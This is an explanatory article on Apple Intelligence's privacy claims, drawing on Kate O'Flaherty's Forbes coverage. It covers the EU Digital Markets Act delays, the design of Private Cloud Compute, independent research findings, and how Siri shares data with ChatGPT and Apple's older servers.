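# Kate O'Flaherty's Forbes coverage of Apple Intelligence and its privacy claims

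## What O'Flaherty reported and what Apple promised

Kate O'Flaherty is a freelance journalist who writes about cybersecurity and privacy. In June 2024 she reported for Forbes on Apple Intelligence, the set of generative AI features Apple had announced that month for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Apple made the unusually strong privacy claim that these features would draw on a person's messages, calendar and apps without giving Apple access to that material.

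ITPro's *Kate O'Flaherty*, her author page at a trade site for IT professionals, lists well over a decade of work for Wired, Forbes, the Guardian, the Observer, the Times and Infosecurity Magazine. TechTarget's *Kate O'Flaherty* also lists the Economist. *Kate O'Flaherty, freelance journalist, cybersecurity*, from Babel PR, a communications agency that had her as a podcast guest, gives her experience as almost 20 years, including editing and copywriting. She specialises in the security of critical national infrastructure, cyber warfare, application security, and UK and US regulation as large technology firms collect ever more data.

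Much of her work explains security to non-specialists. For ITPro she has written guides to passkeys (a replacement for passwords), the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and the security threats from generative AI, mostly for business owners and managers. She has also written straight news, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Kate O'Flaherty* page lists a run of short reports from July 2022, including one on unpatched flaws in GPS devices that let attackers track and disrupt vehicles. Apple's AI announcement fell well within this beat, and within two weeks it had also led to a dispute with a regulator.

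### Apple Intelligence and the promise of June 2024

Apple Intelligence is a group of generative models built into Apple's operating systems. These models produce text or images on request. Apple says the system can rewrite or proofread emails, summarise missed messages, edit photos, generate images and carry out tasks through the voice assistant Siri. It personalises results using information from across the device's apps, such as upcoming calendar events.

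The privacy question arises because an assistant inside a phone, unlike a chatbot in a web browser, can draw on more than what its user types into it. It can use correspondence and appointments that the owner never chose to submit to anyone, some of which concern other people.

In a press release on 10 June 2024, Apple (2024) promised that users would not have to choose between capable AI that understands their personal context and strong privacy protection. The phone would handle requests itself where it could. If a request needed a larger model, the phone would send it, with only the data relevant to the task, to Apple's own server system, Private Cloud Compute. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, said that the system uses the data to fulfil the request and "never stores it, making sure it's never accessible to anyone, including Apple". He added that independent experts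 would be able to verify the protections.

Under an ordinary privacy policy, a company promises not to misuse data, and customers must trust it to comply. Apple went further by promising that it would be unable to see the data, and it invited outsiders to check. It repeated the promise in June 2026 for a rebuilt Siri. Florian Schaub, who studies usable privacy at the University of Michigan, said in Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code, but that Apple's openness "at least facilitates external validation of their claims". Most iPhone owners therefore depend on researchers to inspect the code and on reporters to explain the findings.

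### The Forbes coverage on record

One article on Apple Intelligence can be firmly attributed to O'Flaherty, "Apple's New AI Security Move Explained", which Forbes published on 22 June 2024. *Big Brother (Tech) is Watching*, a short paper by Harris, a law student at Ohio State University, cites it for Apple's decision to delay AI features in the European Union because of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms. The paper also cites it for Apple's reason, which Harris describes as a fear of losing control over the security of personal data once another company takes responsibility for it.

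Apple held back three features in the EU, but Harris's summary reads as though all of iOS 18, that year's iPhone operating system, came late there. Harris's next sentence names the three features correctly, so the error may just be loose phrasing, and there is no reason to attribute it to O'Flaherty.

This account of her coverage is based on that citation, not on the text of her Forbes articles, and she may well have written other articles on Apple Intelligence between 2024 and 2026. The citation does not include her opinion of Apple's decision, which cannot be reliably inferred from a headline.

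Another Forbes report is of uncertain authorship, because the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) summarised it without naming the reporter. The IAPP brief is undated but was written before iOS 18 came out. Forbes expected Apple's AI functions to work without cloud processing. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, welcomed this because users could take comfort that their requests were "less likely to be monitored and analysed by Apple and third parties".

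The forecast was only partly right, since Apple announced both on-device and cloud processing. Moore's reasoning holds for requests that stay on the phone. For requests sent to the cloud, any reassurance depends on whether Private Cloud Compute works as Apple describes. Moore's "less likely" was also a much more cautious claim than Federighi's "never".

### The delay in the European Union

O'Flaherty's article appeared a day after the news it covered. On Friday 21 June 2024, Apple announced that its AI features would not reach EU users that year, as DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024) reported. The company's statement, which appears in TechRadar's *Apple won't bring Apple Intelligence to EU 'over regulatory uncertainties'*, also applied to iPhone Mirroring, which puts the phone's screen on a Mac, and improvements to screen sharing. Apple said it was concerned that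 the DMA's interoperability requirements might force it to "compromise the integrity of our products" and so put users' privacy and data at risk.

Interoperability means that other companies' products can work with a platform as well as the platform owner's do. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains the rule at issue, Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), in its *EU Citizens Q&A*. A "gatekeeper", a company the Commission has designated because many businesses depend on its platform to reach customers, must give third parties free access to the same hardware and software features of its operating system that its own services use. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DMA, or 20% if the company repeats the infringement.

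This demand may be modest for an ordinary app feature, but it is large for an assistant. If Siri can find a message and then act on it in another app, a rival assistant has a claim to equivalent access, and material that Apple had promised not to see even itself could then pass to a company with different practices. This is the most charitable reading of Apple's objection, and it fits the reason Harris takes from O'Flaherty's article.

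The rule does allow a gatekeeper to take measures to protect the integrity of its system, provided they are strictly necessary, proportionate and duly justified. The question was therefore whether Apple could have opened its AI features with adequate safeguards, and in 2024 Apple did not publicly explain why it could not.

Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, rejected the security argument. Engadget's *EU competition chief jabs at Apple from both sides over AI delay* quotes her calling the decision a "stunning, open declaration" that Apple knew its AI rollout to be "another way of disabling competition where they have a stronghold already". She offered little support for this accusation about Apple's motive. AppleInsider noted that she was briefly answering a question in a Q&A session and that nobody pressed her for details.

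In *Some European users will get access to Apple Intelligence after all*, Meyer (2024) complained in Fortune that by August neither Apple nor the Commission had described exactly how the DMA would endanger users. He could only speculate that letting outsiders use the functions that Apple's assistant controls might create a security problem. He was inclined to give Vestager's charge some credence because Apple often raised security when regulators told it to open up, and the dire results had not followed when the DMA forced it to admit rival app stores.

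Meyer also noticed that Apple's test software for the Mac excluded only China from the new features. The Commission had designated iOS and iPadOS as gatekeeper platforms but not macOS, so this is decent evidence that the legal obligation drove the decision, as Apple maintained. It does not help much in choosing between the motive Apple gave and the one Vestager alleged, because a company afraid of unsafe access and a company afraid of competition would both launch where the obligation did not apply. By Meyer's figures, the EU had about 20 times as many iPhone and iPad users as Mac users, so Apple was giving up a good deal by waiting.

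Harris also points out that worry about other companies handling personal data had not stopped Apple from partnering with OpenAI to bring ChatGPT to the iPhone. This is only partly inconsistent, because Apple chose OpenAI and set the terms of an optional link, whereas the DMA would require it to deal with companies it had not chosen.

In February 2024 Apple announced that it would remove Home Screen web apps, websites that open from an icon like ordinary apps, for EU users, citing complex security and privacy concerns. It reversed the decision on 1 March after discussions with the European Commission, which maintains that the DMA neither required nor justified the removal. The Commission is a party to the argument, but Apple's reversal still suggests that at least one of its security objections to the DMA was open to negotiation.

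The delay to Apple Intelligence ended too. In late October 2024, as the first features went out elsewhere with iOS 18.1, Silicon Republic's *Apple Intelligence is coming to the EU in April 2025* (2024) reported that EU iPhones and iPads would get them the following April. Apple (2025) confirmed the date on 21 February, and *Apple Rolls Out iOS 18.4 With New Languages, Emojis & Apple Intelligence* (Jackson, 2025) reported on 2 April that the update was out. Apple repeated its privacy claims in the February announcement but did not mention the DMA, so readers who had followed the story since O'Flaherty's article did not learn from it how Apple had settled the security problem.

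### The dispute returns with Siri AI

The same rule caused a second delay in 2026, this time of Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple unveiled on 8 June. Apple announced the delay that day in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get Siri AI, and neither would the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone that has it. Macs and the Vision Pro headset would still get it.

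Apple was now much more specific than in 2024. It said EU regulators wanted any AI system to have nearly unlimited access to a user's device, including the ability to read and send messages, make purchases and open files without the user's ongoing oversight. It added that security researchers had already shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes an interview with the French outlet Numerama in which Greg Joswiak, an Apple executive, gave another reason. Siri AI builds an index of the user's communications and data so that it can answer questions about them, and Apple fears what outsiders might extract if it has to open access to that index.

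Apple had proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants could safely reach the same capabilities. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU first and phase in the intermediary over 18 months. The Commission refused. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that Apple alone had decided to withhold Siri AI and that the company had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. He compared granting one to a police officer excusing a driver from the speed limit, according to the Associated Press (2026).

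These two versions conflict less than they seem to. Both describe a period in which Siri AI has full access while its rivals wait, which an engineer would call a phased rollout and a regulator would call an exemption. The Commission objects that 18 months would be long enough to entrench Apple in a new market, while Apple says that opening access on the first day would be unsafe. Neither party's public statement sets out the technical terms of the proposal, so an outsider can't judge whether a safe version could have been ready sooner.

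The two sides also differ over what equal access would involve. The European Commission says it would require user consent, which Apple's notice does not mention. But Apple is right that the demand is broad. In April 2026 the Commission proposed measures under the same article that would let competing AI services act inside apps on Google's Android phones, for instance to send an email or order food. These measures confirm that the access would be extensive, but they also make it harder to see the demand as hostility to Apple, since Google faces it too.

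Pixel Envy found both sides' appeals to security a little hollow. It pointed to the Mac, where Apple was launching Siri AI on a relatively unrestricted system that already runs plenty of third-party software. This suggests that Siri AI and outside access can coexist. Apple tolerates the risks on the Mac, but they may still be large.

Talks continued on 30 June, when Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, held a video call with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital rules. An EU spokesperson called it constructive, but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*, judged that they had probably agreed on very little. On 18 August Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, reported that Apple still had no clear timetable for EU iPhones and iPads. Apple released its major software updates for the year on 14 September, according to its *Archive*.

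## How Apple handles a request on the phone and in its cloud

Apple's June 2024 promise covers both the requests a phone handles itself and those it sends to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). For example, the phone ranks notifications itself but uses PCC to generate an image.

### Ranking notifications on the phone

The Priority Notifications feature identifies the most important alerts on a phone. To do this, it has to process the alerts, which may include private messages or news from a bank. Apple says a model on the device makes the selection.

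A phone can only run fairly small models. In June 2026, Apple announced a standard on-device model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and a larger one, for its most capable devices, with 20 billion. The larger model uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. It is stored in flash storage, and the phone loads the parts a request needs into working memory.

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 account of its server design, explains that local processing is safer because users control their own devices, researchers can inspect the hardware and software, and data spread across individual phones gives an attacker no central target.

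In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found that a background process decides, without telling the user, which requests stay local, and that no setting restricts Apple Intelligence to local models. On macOS 15.4, proofreading and rewriting ran on the computer, while summarising a text or turning it into a table went to PCC. They warn that all of a user's emails go to PCC for summarising, but this looks too broad, because their own table lists Mail's automatic preview summaries as local.

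The same table lists image generation as local, but Apple has since moved it to PCC. A user who learned in 2025 which features stayed on the device would now be wrong about image generation.

### Generating an image in the cloud

When a user types a description into Image Playground, Apple's image generator, the phone assembles a request containing the description, the name of the model to use and some settings. Apple says its software identifies the data a model needs for the task, but its privacy page describes this selection only in general terms. The selection matters more for a question about someone's messages than for an image, because the request may have to include the messages.

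The phone also needs permission to use the service. Apple wants to know that a request comes from an eligible device, but not which one. The phone therefore identifies itself to one Apple service and receives a long-lived token, which it presents to a second service to get a batch of single-use tokens. Both services use blind signatures, in which the server signs a token without seeing its final form, like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Apple can later recognise its own signature, but it cannot match the token to the phone that requested it.

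Next, the phone contacts a load balancer, which spreads work across the data centre. The load balancer returns a small group of PCC servers, or nodes, that are likely to be free. It has no information about who the user is, so it cannot direct a particular person's request to a particular machine.

Before sending anything, the phone checks each node's attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of the software the node is running. The attestation includes measurements of the code that change if anyone alters it. The phone looks for these measurements in a public log of approved releases. Apple can add entries to this log but cannot remove them undetected. If the measurements are not in the log, the phone does not use the node. Otherwise, it encrypts the request so that only the nodes it has checked can decrypt it.

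The encrypted request then travels through a relay run by another company, which can see the phone's internet address but cannot read the request. The relay hides that address from PCC, which can read the request. Dittmar and colleagues point out that this separation holds only while Apple and the relay operator do not share address information. A gateway checks the single-use token, and the node decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, generates the image and returns it.

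The node deletes each request after replying. It also periodically recycles the memory it uses for requests, and it discards the encryption keys for its storage at every restart, so anything left there by mistake becomes unreadable. Apple may keep the approximate size of the request and reply, the feature used and the time taken, but it says it cannot link these records to a user's account.

### The five requirements

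Apple designed this process around five requirements, and each answers a weakness of ordinary cloud services.

| Requirement | Threat | Apple's main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Personal data survives in logs or storage after the reply | The node uses the data only for the request, then deletes it |
| Enforceable guarantees | A promise depends on equipment that can break it, such as a load balancer that records requests during troubleshooting | Equipment outside the nodes never holds the decryption keys |
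| No privileged runtime access | An administrator, or a criminal with an administrator's password, copies data during an outage | The nodes have no remote login or debugging tools, and only pre-specified logs can leave them |
| Non-targetability | An attacker compromises a few nodes and steers one person's requests to them | Tokens and the relay hide the sender, and each request is readable by only a few nodes |
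| Verifiable transparency | The company shows researchers one version of the software and runs another | Phones trust only software whose measurements are in the public log |

Non-targetability must also hold against someone who can physically tamper with servers. Apple photographs the components of each node at high resolution before sealing it, then checks it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple also commissions independent audits of how it sets up, checks and protects its nodes, and has published reports for periods up to 30 April 2026. The auditor expressly gives no opinion on Apple's AI services, so the reports do not cover Apple Intelligence as a whole.

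Apple also gives itself up to 90 days after logging a software release to publish the software, so a phone may trust a release that outside researchers have not yet been able to examine. Researchers could still catch a harmful release later, which should deter Apple from shipping one, but some users' data might already have passed through it.

### Why this is not end-to-end encryption

With end-to-end encryption, as in Apple's iMessage, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, and the company carrying it cannot. PCC encrypts a request all the way from the phone to the node, but the node is Apple's computer, and it has to decrypt the request because the model can only process readable text.

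Homomorphic encryption is a way to compute on data without decrypting it, but it is still far too slow for this purpose. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI servers, one such system produces only about 0.2 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that speed, a 100-word answer would take roughly ten minutes.

Apple can hide a query from its own server for simpler tasks, such as looking up a ready-made image to suggest. The phone uses a technique called private information retrieval, which fetches the image without revealing the request to the server. Generating a new image requires a large model to process the description, so Apple relies on the PCC node's hardware and software to keep the data from leaving. PCC users therefore need assurance about what the server does with their data, which iMessage users don't need for the text of their messages.

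### What outside researchers found

In *PCC*, the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the design within days of the June 2024 announcement, using only Apple's description. It called the conventional security "excellent" and thought the design far better than many existing ones. But it noted that Apple effectively owned the attestation keys, which limited what attestation could assure users. It also noted that Apple's graphics hardware had a known flaw that could expose a model's output to another program on the same machine, and that stripping identifying details from a request's routing information does not remove a name or address in the request itself.

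Its biggest question was whether Apple would ever train models in PCC. Trained models retain traces of their data, so training would break Apple's promise to keep nothing. Apple said in June 2026 that it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. This answers the question only as a matter of policy.

Apple soon gave researchers tools for running the Private Cloud Compute (PCC) server software on a Mac, along with source code for some key components, and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws (*Security research on Private Cloud Compute*). According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher used those tools to find a serious flaw that undermined PCC's privacy guarantees, and received $150,000.

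Dittmar and colleagues, based mainly at the Hasso Plattner Institute and TU Darmstadt in Germany, studied the system from the user's side, asking whether Apple's devices follow the published protocol, whether undocumented settings affect privacy, and how good the model is. They took apart the relevant programs on a Mac running macOS 15.5 and confirmed the results on a research iPhone running iOS 26.2. They then asked the Notes app to summarise a text, traced the messages between background processes, and found that the devices do use the PCC protocol.

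They then tampered with the tokens. The system rejected expired single-use tokens, as it should, but other results did not match Apple's description:

- A "single-use" token worked between two and five times.
- Tokens from another Mac worked, even in combination with the first Mac's own. Apple's documentation says PCC checks that a single-use token derives from the long-lived token sent with it.
- PCC accepted a long-lived token after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros.
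- Each single-use token comes with an extra value that ties it to a long-lived token. Someone holding all three pieces could tell which requests belong together, although Apple gives all three only to the node that processes the request.

None of these flaws let the researchers read anyone's request. Most of them weaken Apple's control over who uses the service and how much. The link between tokens matters more for privacy because it could help a compromised node group one person's requests. It would not reveal the person's name. The researchers reported the problems to Apple, which clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or checks.

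The study also includes the first independent benchmarks of the PCC model. Apple offers no general chat interface to it, so the researchers disabled some of a Mac's security protections and built one. Between December 2025 and early March 2026 they ran MMLU, a standard multiple-choice knowledge test. The model scored noticeably below Apple's published results when they used Apple's 2024 prompting method. It did better when they asked it to reason step by step, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview still led by between 16.7% and 22.8%.

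The researchers also tested the judgement of Apple's model. It and three rivals disagreed on 14 of 31 variations on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to save from a runaway trolley. When the researchers gave Apple's model identical CVs under names suggesting different racial groups, it declined to choose. When forced to choose, it always picked the first candidate, which is arbitrary but not evidence of racial bias. The researchers inferred from such differences between the models that Apple was running its own model, not a rival's.

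They also found that the model's answers did not depend on earlier requests, which is consistent with Apple's privacy claims. This is fairly weak evidence that Apple deletes requests, because a server that secretly stored them but didn't use them would give the same answers.

Connecting the source code to the working service is harder. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the form a computer runs. If a build is reproducible, anyone can compile the published source and check that the result matches the official binary exactly. Apple publishes the binaries but only part of the source, and its builds are not reproducible. Researchers therefore have to work out what the binaries do without the labels that would make them easier to read. For example, Apple's source code contains a signature check that should have rejected the altered tokens, yet the live service accepted them. The researchers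 think Apple has not switched the check on, but nobody could have learned that from the source alone.

### What attestation cannot prove

Even if the source and binary match perfectly, someone still has to establish that the program behaves well, because attestation only identifies the program on a server. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) examines this gap using Apple Reference Image, a system Apple introduced in September 2026 to show that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The phone sends the raw image to PCC, which must decrypt it to verify it and turn it into a finished picture.

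Husain and Nguyen built a small simulation with two server programs. Both processed a photograph and returned it, but one also secretly kept a gradient, the set of adjustments a training step would make to a model. They entered both programs in the simulated log of approved software. Across 27 photographs, both programs passed every check and returned identical files.

The gradient for each photograph took up only about 48 KB, but it was enough to recover a 64 × 64 pixel version almost perfectly. In the kind of network used, the adjustment to one artificial neuron's weights equals the adjustment to its bias (a constant the neuron adds) multiplied by the image, *x*. Dividing the first adjustment by the second therefore gives *x*, provided the second is not zero. A server could delete a photograph but keep its gradient, and so still have what amounts to a copy.

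As Husain and Nguyen say, this does not show that Apple keeps anything. Their simulation did not run on PCC or on Apple's research tools, and the program that secretly saved gradients could write to persistent storage. A PCC node loses the keys to its storage at every restart and restricts what can leave in its logs, so a program that saved gradients there would also need a way to get them out. Apple would have to approve and log that program, and researchers could examine it once Apple published it.

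Husain and Nguyen's logical point holds despite these objections. PCC can prove to a phone that a node is running a particular approved release, but someone has to analyse the software to establish that the release neither learns from the data nor keeps any of it. Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple explicitly prohibit learning from these images, give the program only temporary memory, and let independent reviewers check what it can store and transmit. The second measure seems especially useful, since it is easier to verify that a program has no way to send data out than to understand everything it does.

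### Gemini and the move to Google Cloud

Two changes in 2026 brought Google into the system, and they have different consequences for privacy. The first was a multi-year agreement, which Google (2026) and Apple announced on 12 January, to build Apple's next models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Scientific American cites a Bloomberg report that Apple's largest model derives from a special version of Gemini, which Google licenses to Apple for about $1 billion a year. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* stresses that the cloud models are nonetheless Apple's own, not Gemini itself.

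The computer a model runs on matters more for privacy than who made the model. A model is essentially a large file of numbers, and using one does not in itself send anything back to the company that helped make it.

The second change, which Apple announced in June in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, was that some requests would run in Google's data centres on NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). Only Apple's most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, needs these GPUs. It handles complex reasoning and tasks in which the AI operates other software. Apple built its image model for its own chips, so the Image Playground request described above should still go to an Apple server.

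Apple says all five requirements carry over unchanged. Its devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved, and it will publish the Google Cloud binaries too. The hardware is new. Intel's processors and NVIDIA's GPUs isolate data while processing it, so the data centre's operator should be unable to read it, and Google's Titan chip checks that each machine has started correctly. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Google and Apple have developed open-source software for the host machines, whose code outsiders can inspect.

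NVIDIA says that with its technology, "not even the system's builders" can look at users' data. Apple, however, does not rely on these isolation features alone, partly because of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. It therefore applies its transparency rules to all the software on the machine and keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the Google hardware in use.

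Apple also requires at least two independent vendors to attest to any component that could leak user data. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) explains that an attacker who compromised only one of Intel, NVIDIA or Google could not defeat the check. This partly answers Trail of Bits' concern about Apple owning the attestation keys, at least for requests that go to Google Cloud.

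Users must nevertheless trust more companies than before. On Apple's own servers, Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the building. On Google Cloud, users also depend on Intel's and NVIDIA's chips and firmware, and on Google's hardware and physical control of the machines. Husain and Nguyen note that having more vendors makes it harder for any one of them to subvert the system, but doesn't stop an Apple-approved program from keeping data.

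InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asks what would happen if a government demanded something of Google that Apple would have resisted. If the protections work, Google has no readable user requests to hand over. An order to help weaken the machines would be a more serious test, and the hardware ledger and the second vendor's attestation would then matter a great deal.

There is much less independent evidence about the Google Cloud servers than about Apple's own. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections there over the summer and later release research tools and an updated security guide. Scientific American wrote at the time that people would largely have to take Apple's word for the arrangement's security until outsiders could inspect it. Dittmar and colleagues finished their measurements in March 2026 and the most recent audit period ended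 in April, so neither covers the Google servers.

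## ChatGPT, messaging apps and rival assistants

PCC protects only the requests that Apple's own models answer on PCC servers. If a user asks ChatGPT instead, the request goes to OpenAI, whose servers the phone cannot verify through attestation. Siri also uses older Apple servers outside PCC, and in 2025 a security researcher found that it was sending the text of users' messages to those servers.

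### What ChatGPT receives

The ChatGPT extension is off until the user turns it on. It can then answer questions through Siri, draft text in Writing Tools, make pictures in Image Playground and respond to what the camera sees.

In iOS 27, the permission step depends on which Siri the phone has. People using Siri AI must explicitly ask for ChatGPT before Siri will send it a prompt, photo or file, and they cannot turn confirmation off, according to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*. The older Siri offers to send a question to ChatGPT if it determines that ChatGPT might have a useful answer, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* says people with the older Siri can still turn off this confirmation, after which Siri sends requests to ChatGPT without asking.

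The Siri AI rule is better for privacy because a question reaches OpenAI only when the user asks for ChatGPT. The older Siri suggests ChatGPT itself, and users can easily get into the habit of tapping yes. Asking for ChatGPT takes little effort. Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, reported that the new Siri app starts with Siri but lets users switch at any time.

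Apple sends OpenAI the request and any attachments, along with the time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use. It hides the phone's IP address but passes on a general location estimated from it, partly so that OpenAI can prevent fraud. The request itself may still identify someone, for example if a user asks ChatGPT to improve a letter with a name and address at the top.

How OpenAI may handle a request depends on whether the user has signed in to a ChatGPT account. If they haven't, OpenAI receives nothing tied to their Apple Account. Apple says OpenAI must use the request only to answer it, must not store the request or the reply unless the law requires it, and must not train models on either. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple's integrations* contains matching commitments.

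When someone uses a ChatGPT account, OpenAI's policies and the user's account settings apply. OpenAI saves the conversations in the account history and may use them to train its models unless the user has turned that off. The stricter terms for people without an account also stop applying if they continue a Siri conversation in the ChatGPT app or on the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's general privacy policy applies.

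Apple also records the number of requests and their approximate size. If the user has opted in to a programme for improving Siri, Apple may store recordings and transcripts of what the user asked ChatGPT through Siri, according to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*.

OpenAI has to follow strict terms for people without an account, but nothing in the design stops it from breaking them. A researcher could check what leaves the phone, but would need access to OpenAI's systems to check that a request had been deleted, so users have to trust the company.

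### Whether the link breaks Apple's promise

In *Apple unintelligent for linking Siri to ChatGPT*, Darío Maestro, a lawyer at the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, called Apple's link between Siri and ChatGPT "a fundamental break from the privacy principles the company has marketed for decades". On a trip to Lisbon, he had asked Siri about the National Tile Museum, relations between Portugal and Spain, and the uses of tiles in Portuguese culture. Each time, Siri asked whether to send the question to ChatGPT.

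Maestro's main complaint is that Apple made its customers choose between a weaker assistant and handing personal data to another company, when they had paid extra to avoid that choice. Apple says that the user decides what to share, and OpenAI says that it does not store or train on requests from people who have not signed in. These would be good answers to an accusation of secret data sharing, but they don't address his main complaint. Apple's June 2024 promise had ruled out that choice, so he had a point about the Siri of that time.

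Siri AI makes the objection much weaker, since Apple's own models can now answer many of the questions that the older Siri passed to ChatGPT. Maestro had urged Apple to build models that met its own privacy principles, and Apple has partly done so, using Google's technology. But Siri AI launched only in English and is not yet available on iPhones in the EU, so many people still have the older Siri.

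Users may also get more assistants to choose from. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* reported that test versions of iOS 27 contained an unannounced system for sending Siri questions to Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT. In September, AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* described code that would let users replace Siri AI altogether. Each company would presumably have its own rules on storage and training, and users would have to learn which applied.

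### AppleStorm and Siri's older servers

Yoav Magid, a researcher at the Israeli company Lumia Security, investigated what Siri sends to Apple and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Lumia sells tools for monitoring how companies use AI, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025) describes his method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

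He used a Mac running macOS Sequoia with Apple Intelligence switched on, and he put a program between the Mac and the internet to read Siri's traffic. Nothing left the machine when he asked Siri for the time, but when he asked about the weather, Siri contacted two Apple servers, one for search and one that he identified as handling dictation.

Magid could read the search traffic straight away. The dictation traffic was harder to read because Siri used certificate pinning, so it accepted only a particular digital certificate. He disabled this check inside Siri's process with a tool that alters running programs.

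The weather question turned out to carry a good deal besides the weather. Siri sent Apple:

- the Mac's coordinates, which were precise enough to identify the café where Magid was working
- a list of weather apps, including one inside a separate Windows system running on the Mac
- the names of other apps that were open
- details of audio on the machine, including the title of a confidential document in the note-taking app Notion

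He then asked Siri to send a WhatsApp message. Siri sent Apple the text, the recipient's phone number and other identifiers, and continued to do so after he told it not to learn from WhatsApp. When he blocked Siri's connection to Apple's servers, the message still reached WhatsApp, so Apple did not need the copy to deliver the message.

Siri handles the text of a dictated message before WhatsApp encrypts it, so someone who dictates a message relying on WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption still gives Apple a copy. This does not mean that Apple can read people's WhatsApp chats, and Magid found that messages sent without Siri did not go to Apple in this way.

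The copy did not go to PCC, because Siri is older than Apple Intelligence and still had its own servers and privacy policy. (CyberScoop's *Research reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence’s data handling* (2025) says at one point that the messages went through PCC, but this contradicts both the article's opening and Magid's account.) PCC deletes a request after answering it, but under Apple's February 2026 policy, *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, Apple may keep transcripts of Siri requests for up to two years and use them to improve its products, including by fine-tuning models. Staff may review some of the transcripts, and Apple may keep those for longer.

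Apple separates these records from the user's account by filing them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour. This makes it difficult to assemble one person's history, but it does not remove a name or phone number from the text of a message.

Magid also found that Siri sent questions for ChatGPT to the relay that passes requests to OpenAI, and sent a second copy of some of them to its own search servers. A user could not have learned about the second copy from the ChatGPT terms alone.

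### Apple's reply

Magid reported his findings in February 2025. By his account, Apple acknowledged the problem in March and said it would work on a fix, then told him in July that this was not a privacy issue with Apple Intelligence. Apple attributed the behaviour to other companies' use of SiriKit, the system that connects their apps to Siri. It told CyberScoop that it "respectfully disagrees" with the research and pointed to SiriKit and Siri's privacy policies.

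The SiriKit explanation is weak. Magid saw the same thing with iMessage, which is Apple's own service. He also built a small messaging app by following Apple's documentation, and Siri sent its messages to Apple too. That result makes it hard to blame WhatsApp for misusing SiriKit.

Apple's policies give it a stronger defense. The February 2026 version discloses that Siri may send contact names, location and the names of installed apps to Apple, and that Apple stores transcripts. These are only examples of what Siri sends, and they do not include open apps or document titles. The policy also says that Apple uses transcripts to develop Siri, which may be the reason for the copying that Magid could not explain. If so, Apple has disclosed the practice, but it would still surprise most people who had heard Apple's promises about PCC.

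AppleStorm is fairly old evidence, because Magid tested a Mac before Siri AI existed and Apple has since introduced a newer way for apps to connect to its assistant. In September, The Star's *Key app developers have yet to embrace Apple's new Siri AI* (2026), a New York Times report, found that WhatsApp and Gmail had not adopted this method and that Siri AI could not search a user's WhatsApp messages. However, actions that developers had set up for the older Siri would still work, so Magid's experiment is worth repeating on iOS 27.

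Google and Meta have a commercial reason to keep their apps out of Siri AI, because they have their own assistants to promote. Security is another reason for developers to stay out. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, told the newspaper that AI assistants could leak private conversations through a security breach. For now, an app that stays out of Siri AI is less convenient for its users but gives them one less security concern.

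### What assistants can do with secure chats

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, examined how Apple's and Google's assistants handle encrypted messages. It found that neither company had given users clear ways to control which apps the AI could reach, and that both documented the subject poorly. EFF was writing before iOS 27, and some of the controls have since changed.

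EFF treats sending and receiving separately. When someone composes a message with one of these assistants, the company usually gets at least a temporary copy. EFF believed Apple kept no transcript unless the user opted in. That does not match Apple's February 2026 policy, under which the company discards the audio by default but may keep the transcript.

Incoming messages are more sensitive because their senders may not know that an assistant is involved. Apple does better here. It says that models on the phone summarise notifications, and that Siri can read out unread messages without sending their contents to Apple. EFF complained that it could find Apple's explanation of how it handles notifications only in a press release, which is an unsuitable place for an important privacy commitment.

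Google's Gemini cannot see notifications by default, but users can grant it access through the Utilities feature. It can then read, summarise and answer notifications, including those from WhatsApp and Signal. EFF found nothing in the Utilities documentation about what Google collects from these notifications. When EFF asked, Google replied that it builds protections and uses data responsibly, but did not say what it collects. EFF inferred that no technical barrier prevents Google from reading the text.

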